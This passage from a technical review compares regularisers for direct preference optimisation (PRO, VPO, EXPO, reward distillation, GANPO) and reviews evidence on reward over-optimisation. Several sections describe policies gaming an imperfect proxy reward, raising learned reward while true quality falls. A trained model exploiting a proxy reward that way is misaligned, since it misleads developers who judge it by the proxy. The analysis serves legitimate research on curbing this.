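$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

where $s(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random opponent, minus one half. If $\mu$ gives every response some probability, the regulariser is zero only when all implicit rewards are equal, which means that the policy is identical to the reference model. It is a full-distribution penalty, although it weights responses by the fixed distribution $\mu$ and not by how often the policy gives them.

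Standard DPO estimates both the preference term and the regulariser from the labelled pairs. Only the preference term needs the labels, and Guo and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to determine the probabilities of unseen responses to estimating the regulariser from the same pairs. They prove that if the regulariser keeps its full form, with a weight $\alpha$, any optimal policy has definite probabilities for all responses. Every unseen response's probability changes by the same factor $C$ relative to the reference model. The probabilities of responses that labellers favoured change by a factor above $C$, and those of responses they disfavoured by a factor below it. With a large enough $\alpha$, an optimum always exists, even for a single comparison, where the DPO loss would keep falling indefinitely as the gap between the two responses widened.

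### Pooling everything unseen into one item

No developer can compute the full regulariser, because it runs over every pair of possible responses. Extra samples would approximate it, but Guo and colleagues put generation at 10 to 100 times slower than training, and any sample would still leave out nearly all responses. Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), instead pools the unseen responses into a single "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability follows by subtraction:

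$$\pi(\mathcal{H}) = 1 - \pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l)$$

Training already computes both probabilities on the right, so the pooled item costs almost nothing. In the version for preference pairs, the loss contains three comparisons with equal weight. One is the labelled pair, and the others set each labelled response against $\mathcal{H}$ and count the result as a tie:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big) - \frac12\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_y-\hat r_{\mathcal H}\big)+\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\mathcal H}-\hat r_y\big)\Big]$$

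In the four-response example, where labellers preferred A to B and nobody judged C or D, the pooled item combines C and D. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A about 0.69, B 0.15, and the pool 0.16. The full regulariser would also preserve the reference model's 19-to-1 ratio between C and D, but the pooled version allows any division of the 0.16, so policy 3 in this table can swap C and D without added penalty.

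| | A | B | C | D | PRO loss | Full reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.105 |
| Policy 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 5.02 | 4.18 |
| Policy 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.635 |

Policies 1 and 2 have the same DPO loss, but PRO's loss is far higher for policy 2. However, PRO's loss is exactly the same for policies 1 and 3, even though the full reverse KL is six times as large for policy 3.

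Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pooling loses the distinction between individual unseen responses. They consider this a much smaller problem than the one it replaces, because the fixed total stops any single response from growing without limit and nearly all unseen responses start out extremely unlikely. As with C2-DPO's fixed total, the first reason is weak for real text. The pool holds practically all the probability throughout, so a response like D could grow to 20% or 90% without changing the pool's total.

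### What PRO penalised in its experiments

An appendix to the paper makes the same observation about the size of the pool and draws a practical conclusion from it. Because $\pi(\mathcal{H})$ stays so close to 1, the pool's implicit reward and its gradient are both practically zero, so Guo and colleagues set $\hat r_{\mathcal H}$ to zero in every experiment they report. The loss for a pair then becomes

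$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big) - \frac12\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_y\big)+\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_y\big)\Big]$$

which contains no unseen response at all. The added terms pull each labelled response back towards its probability under the reference model. The minimum is at implicit rewards of about 0.76 and −0.76. With $\beta = 0.1$, that makes the preferred response about 1,900 times as likely as before and the dispreferred one 1,900 times less likely. In this form PRO is a close relative of C2-DPO, whose logarithmic version also keeps the two implicit rewards equal and opposite. Its results are evidence about holding labelled responses in place, and only indirectly about a full-distribution penalty.

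Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with $\beta = 0.1$. During training they repeatedly measured the length of the model's responses and how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred them to the dataset's preferred responses. Under DPO, length rose sharply and the win rate dropped substantially. Under PRO, both stayed close to their first measured values. Under Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, average length also rose, from 114 to 236, and the win rate fell by 6.6%.

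They also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. The table includes noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which learns from numerical ratings of single responses, and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Each method's scores are its best over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
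| Starting model | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 19.8% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4% | 14.6% | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| NCA | 17.2% | 13.4% | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| PRO, trained on pairs | 20.2% | 19.6% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| PRO, trained on good/bad marks | 20.5% | 21.5% | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

PRO's ten-point gain on IFEval stands out, but KTO and NCA also beat DPO there by six or seven points without PRO's regulariser. Like PRO, both score the absolute likelihood of each labelled response, which may be what helps. On AlpacaEval, PRO trained on pairs was level with DPO before the correction for length and beat it by about two points after. DPO did slightly better on ARC, a set of school science questions.

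To unbalance the data, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in the Anthropic data and kept all the bad ones. With the settings that had worked on the full data, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons and KTO 22.6%, and both models produced long runs of repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ tenfold and then a hundredfold did not fix the problem. Raising PRO's $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 10 increased its win rate to 35.2%, and raising it to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%. At 25, the win rate fell to 52.0%.

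This happens because the coin-toss regulariser pulls harder as a response moves away from its reference probability, but only up to a limit. Relative to the preference term, $\alpha$ sets the limit and $\beta$ sets how soon the pull reaches it. A hundred bad responses for every good one can push harder than this limit, and increasing $\beta$ does not raise it. The reverse KL has no such limit because its gradient contains the log ratio itself.

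The 57.2% is higher than the 53.4% that PRO reached on the full dataset, but the full-data run used the default $\alpha$ of 2.5 and may have been under-regularised. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the bad responses instead, tuning $\alpha$ mattered much less, and the win rate stayed between 47.8% and 50.6% for every value they tried.

### Using a reward model to label extra responses

To constrain the ratio between C and D, the loss has to contain C and D. Fisch and colleagues make this possible with a separate reward model, which can score any response a developer has on file. They train the reward model $r$ on the labelled pairs and then fit the policy's implicit reward to it with a squared error:

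$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\beta\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_1)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

They call this reward model distillation. Like IPO, it trains towards a finite gap, but the target for each pair depends on the estimated difference in quality between the two responses. The pairs need no human labels, and Fisch and colleagues prove that with sufficiently diverse pairs the loss has the same solution as the KL-regularised objective. The reward model scores all the responses once, in parallel, before policy training starts, which is much quicker than generating text during training.

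Suppose a developer adds C and D to the four-response example and the reward model gives A a reward of $\log 3$ and the others zero. With $\beta = 1$, distillation gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.006, much like policy 1. If the reward model mistakenly gives D a reward of 5, the same loss gives D a probability of 0.45. Distillation removes the freedom that DPO leaves, but it relies on the reward model's estimates, which no human comparison has checked for C or D.

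For this reason Fisch and colleagues add a pessimistic version. They take a set of reward models that all fit the labelled data reasonably well, and look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference model across that set. They show that this amounts to adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased, particularly in the pessimistic version. These results support using the method to defend against misleading labels. Drift to unseen responses is a different problem, but an explicit penalty may help with both.

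### Responses drawn from the starting model

A developer can also penalise the policy for making stored responses from the reference model less likely. On average, this penalty is the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Minimising it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on text that the starting model wrote.

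Unlike PRO, this penalty separates policy 3 from policy 1. The forward KL is 0.115 for policy 1, 0.645 for policy 3 and 3.03 for policy 2. Policy 3 scores badly because it assigns almost no probability to C. The reference model gave C 19% of the time, so C would often appear among the stored responses.

The penalty is much weaker when the probability comes from all of the reference model's responses, a little from each. In the next table, a policy assigns 20% probability to some strange response and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor.

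| Probability of the strange response under the reference model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| $10^{-50}$ | 0.22 | 22.5 |

Suppose the trained model gives a strange response a fifth of the time, and the reference model gives it once in a million times. The stored samples from the reference model will hardly ever include it. In those samples, ordinary responses have only become about 20% less likely, so the penalty is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ however strange the new response is. Under reverse KL, the samples come from the trained model, so about a fifth of them would be the strange response, each with a very large log ratio.

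Forward KL still limits the total amount of this drift. If it equals $k$, then at most a share $1-e^{-k}$ of the policy's responses can be ones the reference model practically never gives, so a forward KL of 0.1 allows a share of up to 9.5%. Forward KL is a poor detector of the drift that worries DPO's critics, but a developer who mainly wants to preserve the range of things a model can say would still have reason to prefer it.

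### How pessimism turns into a penalty on stored responses

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical reason for adding such a term to DPO. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and some of them fit only because they promise very high rewards for responses that nobody judged. A pessimist should choose, among the reward functions that fit well, one that promises little. Let $\ell(r,\mathcal{D})$ be the usual loss for a reward model and $J^*(r)$ the highest value that any policy could reach on the KL-regularised objective if $r$ were the true reward. Their method, VPO, then minimises

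$$\ell(r,\mathcal{D}) + \alpha\,J^*(r)$$

There is an obstacle, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the fit unchanged but raises or lowers $J^*$ at will. Cen and colleagues remove it by requiring rewards to average zero over a fixed calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which the developer chooses. The rest follows from the closed form. For the best policy $\pi_r$, the quantity $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every response, so its average is the same under any distribution. Averaging over $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ makes the reward disappear:

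$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

VPO can therefore train the policy directly on the DPO loss plus $\alpha$ times this expression. If the calibration distribution is the reference model, the expression is $\beta$ times the forward KL.

In the four-response example, policies 1 and 2 correspond to reward functions that fit the comparison between A and B equally well. When both reward functions are shifted to average zero over the reference model's responses, policy 1's has a value of 0.115 and policy 2's has a value of 3.03, nearly all of it from D, so VPO's loss is lower for policy 1. If each response has its own score, the DPO loss has zero gradient with respect to the scores of C and D. The penalty's gradient with respect to each score is proportional to the difference between that response's probabilities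 under the policy and the reference model, so C and D keep their original probabilities at the optimum. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, the best policy is policy 1.

Cen and colleagues also show that the result is the solution to a game. The policy maximises its value while an adversary picks the reward function, and the adversary pays for every departure from the recorded preferences:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ J(r,\pi) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ell(r,\mathcal{D}) \Big\}$$

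For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. The guarantee still needs coverage, because its constants become very large if the comparisons barely vary in some direction of the feature space.

They tested VPO on ARC-Challenge, using Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL. For each science question, they paired the correct answer with each of three wrong ones. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training iterations and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. These results are useful evidence about long training but weaker evidence about unseen responses, because the pairs already contained every answer option, so there was no plausible unseen answer for the model to drift to.

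VPO's better-known results on AlpacaEval 2 come from an online version, which collects new comparisons as it trains. This version reverses the sign of the penalty to push the policy away from the calibration distribution and make it explore, so its results are not evidence for keeping a policy close to its starting point. It reached 22.5% against DPO's 20.5% after one round, but by the third round both were at 22.2%.

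### A supervised term as an adversarial regulariser

A developer can also use the preferred responses in the dataset as the calibration distribution. The added term is then $-\alpha\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. Practitioners had already added similar terms to DPO for practical reasons such as improving reasoning, and Cen and colleagues point out the resemblance to the DPO-Positive objective. Liu, Lu and colleagues reached a similar algorithm at about the same time in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), whose subtitle calls the supervised loss "implicitly an adversarial regularizer". According to Cen and colleagues, that algorithm corresponds to a different choice of calibration distribution, and its guarantee covers more general reward functions than linear ones.

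According to the theory, a term that mentions only labelled responses can affect others because raising the probability of A takes probability from everything else, including D. The effect differs from that of the forward KL, though. In the four-response example, with one score per response, the supervised term keeps raising A's probability, and in the limit the model always gives A. C's probability falls to zero along with D's, even though the reference model often gave C and no labeller objected to it.

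For long responses the mechanism is less direct, because making one particular 200-token answer a thousand times as likely takes almost no probability from the rest. Any restraint then comes through shared weights, as the model learns to write more like the preferred answers in general. If a different model wrote those answers, as in many synthetic datasets, the supervised term pulls the policy towards that model's style rather than back towards its starting point.

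### Losses without an implicit reward

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, arrive at the forward KL in a different way. They object that DPO changes the policy even on prompts where the reference model was already right. Suppose the reference model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, and 75% of judges prefer A. DPO's implicit rewards start at zero, which corresponds to a 50–50 split among judges, so with $\beta = 1$ it trains the policy to give A 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can both improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor and leave the policy unchanged where the reference model is already optimal.

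They propose two losses under the name EXPO. The compositional loss removes the reference model from the preference term and puts it in a separate penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

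In the 75–25 case, the preference term and the penalty are both already at their minima, so the policy does not change. In the four-response example, A and B start out equally likely, and the loss behaves exactly like VPO's with $\beta = 1$.

The regression loss has no such penalty. It asks the policy's relative preference for $y_w$ over $y_l$ to match a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the label:

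$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l)-\big[\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-\lambda)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $p(y_w\succ y_l)$ stands for $\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$. This depends only on the ratio of the two labelled probabilities, so it is identical for policies 1, 2 and 3.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on a prompt with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a very small $\lambda$, the compositional loss recovered those probabilities, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the most popular response. Whether DPO and IPO failed here depends on what users want. A model that matches the judges' preferences keeps some variety but also gives the least popular response one time in ten.

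They then trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues and on film reviews, and used GPT-4 to compare the dialogue responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Both EXPO losses had significantly higher win rates than DPO and IPO. The regression loss constrains unseen responses no more than DPO does, so a penalty on them cannot be the only source of the improvement, and dropping the implicit reward may matter as much.

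### Every next token, but only along the dataset's responses

The exact sum over next tokens that Amini and colleagues use needs no sampled text if the preceding tokens come from the dataset. Token-level DPO, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Fisch and colleagues mention among related methods, works this way. It brings into the DPO loss the forward KL at each position of a dataset response, added up along the response:

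$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

This covers far more than the words in the dataset. If A, B, C and D were four single-token responses, the sum at the first position would be the full forward KL over all of them, and policy 3 would again look much worse than policy 1. In longer text, a generated response that departs from the dataset's wording first differs at some token, and the divergence at that position includes that token.

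The penalty does not cover what the model writes after it departs from a dataset response. If the policy gives each token of a dataset response a probability of 0.5, half of its own responses differ from it by the first token and 99.9% by the tenth. Almost everything users read would therefore follow text that the penalty did not cover. A developer might also want to give more weight to text the policy is likely to reach, but the penalty counts divergence at the 150th token of a dataset response as much as divergence at the first, although the policy itself would almost never get that far. The penalty probably still restrains the model somewhat on other text because the weights are shared, and a model that continues many dataset prefixes as before is likely to continue similar prefixes as before.

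### Comparing hidden states

All of these penalties compare probabilities of strings. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, argue that this is a crude measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" as a string and far from it in meaning, while "Good morning to you" shares no words with it and means nearly the same. They propose to compare the models' hidden states, the vectors in the final layer from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty to DPO or a similar loss:

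$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{D}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of hidden states that the policy and the reference model produce when they process the same text. Neither distribution has a formula, so Jiang and colleagues estimate the divergence as generative adversarial networks do. They train a smaller network, called a discriminator, to tell which model a hidden state came from, and train the policy to make that harder. If even the best possible discriminator could do no better than guess, the two distributions would be identical.

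GANPO uses one discriminator for preferred responses and another for dispreferred ones. Each training step runs the policy and the reference model over a labelled pair, which gives four sets of hidden states. It then updates the discriminators, followed by the policy, which is trained on the combined loss. The discriminator for preferred responses also learns to rank the policy's hidden states above those that the reference model produces for dispreferred responses, so the signal contains some information about quality as well as distance.

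Jiang and colleagues report that GANPO consistently improves AlpacaEval 2 results across several models, performs similarly to the unmodified methods on other tasks, and modestly increases computation. They also report that it is more robust than token-level regularisation to noisier sampling and to changes in the kind of input.

GANPO still computes its penalty on hidden states for the dataset's responses, so the penalty never includes a response like D. It also compares the two models' distributions of hidden states over a batch, rather than their hidden states for the same response, so the hidden states for individual responses could change a lot as long as the overall distribution stayed the same. If GANPO restrains unseen responses, it is because the network uses the same internal representations for them. That link could be stronger than the one through $\beta$, since the penalty acts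 on the representations directly, but the formula doesn't show how strong it is. Sampling from the trained policy and measuring its reverse KL, as Asadi and colleagues did for DPO, would be a direct way to find out.

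## Whether a wider penalty reduces over-optimisation

A penalty for departing from the reference model can help by keeping the policy at a lower KL divergence or by improving its answers at the same divergence. If quality peaks at a divergence of 20 and training normally runs on to 60, a penalty that holds the policy at 20 produces a much better final model. But a developer could get that model without the penalty, by saving copies of the policy during training and keeping the one from the peak. The penalty therefore improves on early stopping only if it gives better answers at the same divergence.

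Distinguishing a penalty that works like early stopping from a more useful one requires plotting true quality against KL divergence for many checkpoints. The first leaves the policy at a different point on the same curve, while the second raises the curve.

### Over-optimisation under a full-distribution penalty

Even a perfectly enforced penalty over all responses allows over-optimisation. In the four-response example, suppose A has a true reward of $\log 3$ and the others have zero, but the reward model mistakenly gives D a score of 5. The closed-form solution then gives these policies:

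| | Probability of A | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.67 | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.92 | 0.02 | 4.43 |

The learned reward keeps rising down the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses. Changing $\beta$ only moves the policy along this curve, because the penalty contains no information about which learned rewards are wrong.

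A wider penalty is more likely to raise the curve when the alternative is DPO. Policy 3 in the previous section is policy 1 with the probabilities of C and D swapped. If C and D are equally good, policy 3 has six times the divergence of policy 1 for the same quality. A penalty that prevented this extra divergence would give better quality at a given divergence.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

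Most of the policies that Gao and colleagues trained against their proxy reward models had 1.2 billion parameters and started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random disagreement.

They optimised with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, draws $n$ responses and returns the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. The divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

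They fitted a different curve to the gold scores for each method. Both curves use $d$, the square root of the reverse KL, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. The coefficients, here called $a$ and $b$, differ between methods. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives the peaks in the table.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d\,(a - b\,d)$ | $d\,(a - b\log d)$ |
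| Value of $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $b$, so their peaks came later and were higher. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They note that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

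Later papers sometimes misreport these results. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, credit Gao and colleagues with finding that the gain in reward grows as the square root of the KL divergence. A square-root curve never falls, so over-optimisation could not occur if this were true of the gold scores. Gao and colleagues do describe roughly this pattern at large divergences, but only for the proxy's scores.

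*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified measure. Gao and colleagues give a counterexample. If gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. They expect the fall to come mainly from responses unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores extrapolate badly. This explanation would support discouraging unfamiliar responses, but it is an interpretation of the curves.

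### What the penalty did to the gold scores

The fitted reinforcement learning curves come from runs with no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty weights. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. With a heavier penalty, the gold score followed the same curve but levelled off earlier, which Gao and colleagues liken to early stopping.

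The penalty raised the proxy score at each level of divergence, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. The proxy score may have risen because no policy has a higher learned reward than the closed-form solution at the same divergence. A penalty that brings the policy closer to that solution should therefore improve the trade-off between proxy score and divergence, but this doesn't guarantee a better trade-off for the gold score.

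Monteiro Paes and colleagues work out how large the gain in learned reward can be. For the best policy, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Averaging this over the best policy's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

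In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. Reinforcement learning could therefore earn more reward for the same divergence, but this applies only to the reward it optimises. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The gain in any other reward equals that reward's covariance with this factor over the reference model's responses. If the largest factors belong to overrated responses, as with D above, the true reward falls.

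PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of it, so the policy diverges more slowly from the starting model. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but do not know why.

The experiment varies the strength of the penalty but not its scope. PPO scores every response the policy generates, so even without a penalty the policy gets feedback on responses outside the preference data, which DPO does not provide. Removing the penalty from PPO is therefore weak evidence about what adding one to DPO would do.

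### Over-optimisation in direct preference losses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods without a reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches a fixed margin. They trained with each loss at seven values of $\beta$ to produce a range of divergences, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

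Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased. Runs with weak regularisation did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The policy had not trained on any example twice when the decline began, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot have caused it.

The amount of over-optimisation depended on both the model and the loss. At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones, and its quality started falling almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

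The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the general form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't determine the exact formula.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer could not have found the peak from these training statistics. Knowing when to stop requires generating responses and judging them. A penalty that reliably stopped the policy near its peak would therefore be useful even if it did not raise the win-rate curve, though the developer would still have to choose its weight.

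Tighter regularisation also had a drawback. Response length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for weaker models and for models kept closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a policy with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the over-optimisation.

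### The explanation through unseen responses

The paper attributes the decline to direct preference losses leaving the model free to raise the probability of unseen responses. In its simplest example, two judges disagree about the same two responses and nobody judges a third, so a policy that minimises the DPO loss can give the third response almost every time.

The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all substantially raised the probability of some unseen sequences and lowered the probabilities of the two compared sequences.

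The small experiment shows that drift can happen, but not whether it caused the worse summaries. IPO constrains unseen responses no more than DPO does, and the policy trained with it drifted in that experiment, yet the largest language model trained with IPO barely over-optimised. So the freedom to drift is not enough to make quality fall. The summarisation results would also look much the same if the policies had only exaggerated some feature of the preferred summaries.

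Likelihood displacement does not explain the decline by itself either. Win rates first improved as preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only later.

### Online and offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a higher curve by changing where the training responses come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, they compared offline and online training with the IPO loss. They first used an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model to relabel the response pairs in each dataset. They trained the offline policies directly on those pairs. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge fresh responses throughout training. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

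On all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena), quality rose and then fell under both online and offline training. The online policies generally did better at a given divergence, and their peak quality was higher. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for it but used only one fixed configuration online.

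Online and offline IPO differ partly in the scope of the penalty. *Generalized Preference Optimization* showed that, on fresh samples, IPO's squared penalty pushes the weights in the same direction as the reverse KL. Online IPO therefore has something close to a full-distribution penalty, while offline IPO has an in-sample one. But online training also collects judgements of the policy's own responses, from a separate preference model that classified pairs more accurately than the policies did. Any of these differences could have raised the curve.

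The smaller preference model learned from the same labels as the offline policies, so the online policies had no additional information from the gold model. Developers who do collect fresh labels could raise the curve further. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of training a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that each round covers a distance of $d/k$. Adding up the rounds gives

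$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

The extra $b\,d\log k$ is a gain at the same total distance, with no change to the penalty. Under this formula, two rounds would double the peak score and ten would multiply it by ten. This is implausible, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down when the rounds become too short.

### Replaying the online data

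Tang and colleagues tested whether the responses themselves explained the online advantage by saving every pair an online run generated and training new policies on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling them keeps every response and label, but the data no longer match the current policy. Training on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

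Coverage therefore cannot fully explain these IPO results, because the shuffled data covered exactly the same responses. The timing matters, as a defender of on-policy penalties would predict, since a stored response helps to measure the policy's departure only while the policy still produces it. But timing also affects the preference signal, because a comparison between two responses bears directly on what the policy should produce more often only while the policy still produces both.

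Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response in each pair, which has no penalty for departing from the reference model. Shuffled data then did about as well as online training. Timing therefore seems to matter less without the penalty, which gives weak support to the idea that it is the penalty that needs fresh samples. However, supervised training also never pushes down the probability of dispreferred responses, and the damage under IPO may come from doing this to responses that the policy has stopped giving.

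Better responses in the dataset did not close the gap. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Including at least one response from the starting model worked better. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

### Changing only the penalty

The summarisation experiments with HyPO by Song and colleagues are a cleaner test, because there HyPO differs from DPO only in its added penalty. HyPO had lower divergence and higher win rates, but the comparison covers only finished models at one value of $\beta$, so it does not show how win rate changes with divergence. An earlier DPO checkpoint with the same divergence as HyPO might have matched its win rate. This is a serious possibility, because weakly regularised DPO runs can peak a quarter of the way through the data.

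The same question applies to PRO's stable response lengths and win rates, and its penalty in those runs covered only labelled responses. To separate the two explanations, one would need to run DPO with and without an on-policy penalty, at several values of $\beta$, and plot true quality against divergence at many checkpoints.

Recent work on these curves has mostly studied optimisation against a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) uses a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and relates the achievable quality to the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. Its formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-$n$ and for policies that reweight the reference model by the learned reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also study this setting. Neither result is direct evidence on whether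 a direct preference loss should penalise unseen responses.

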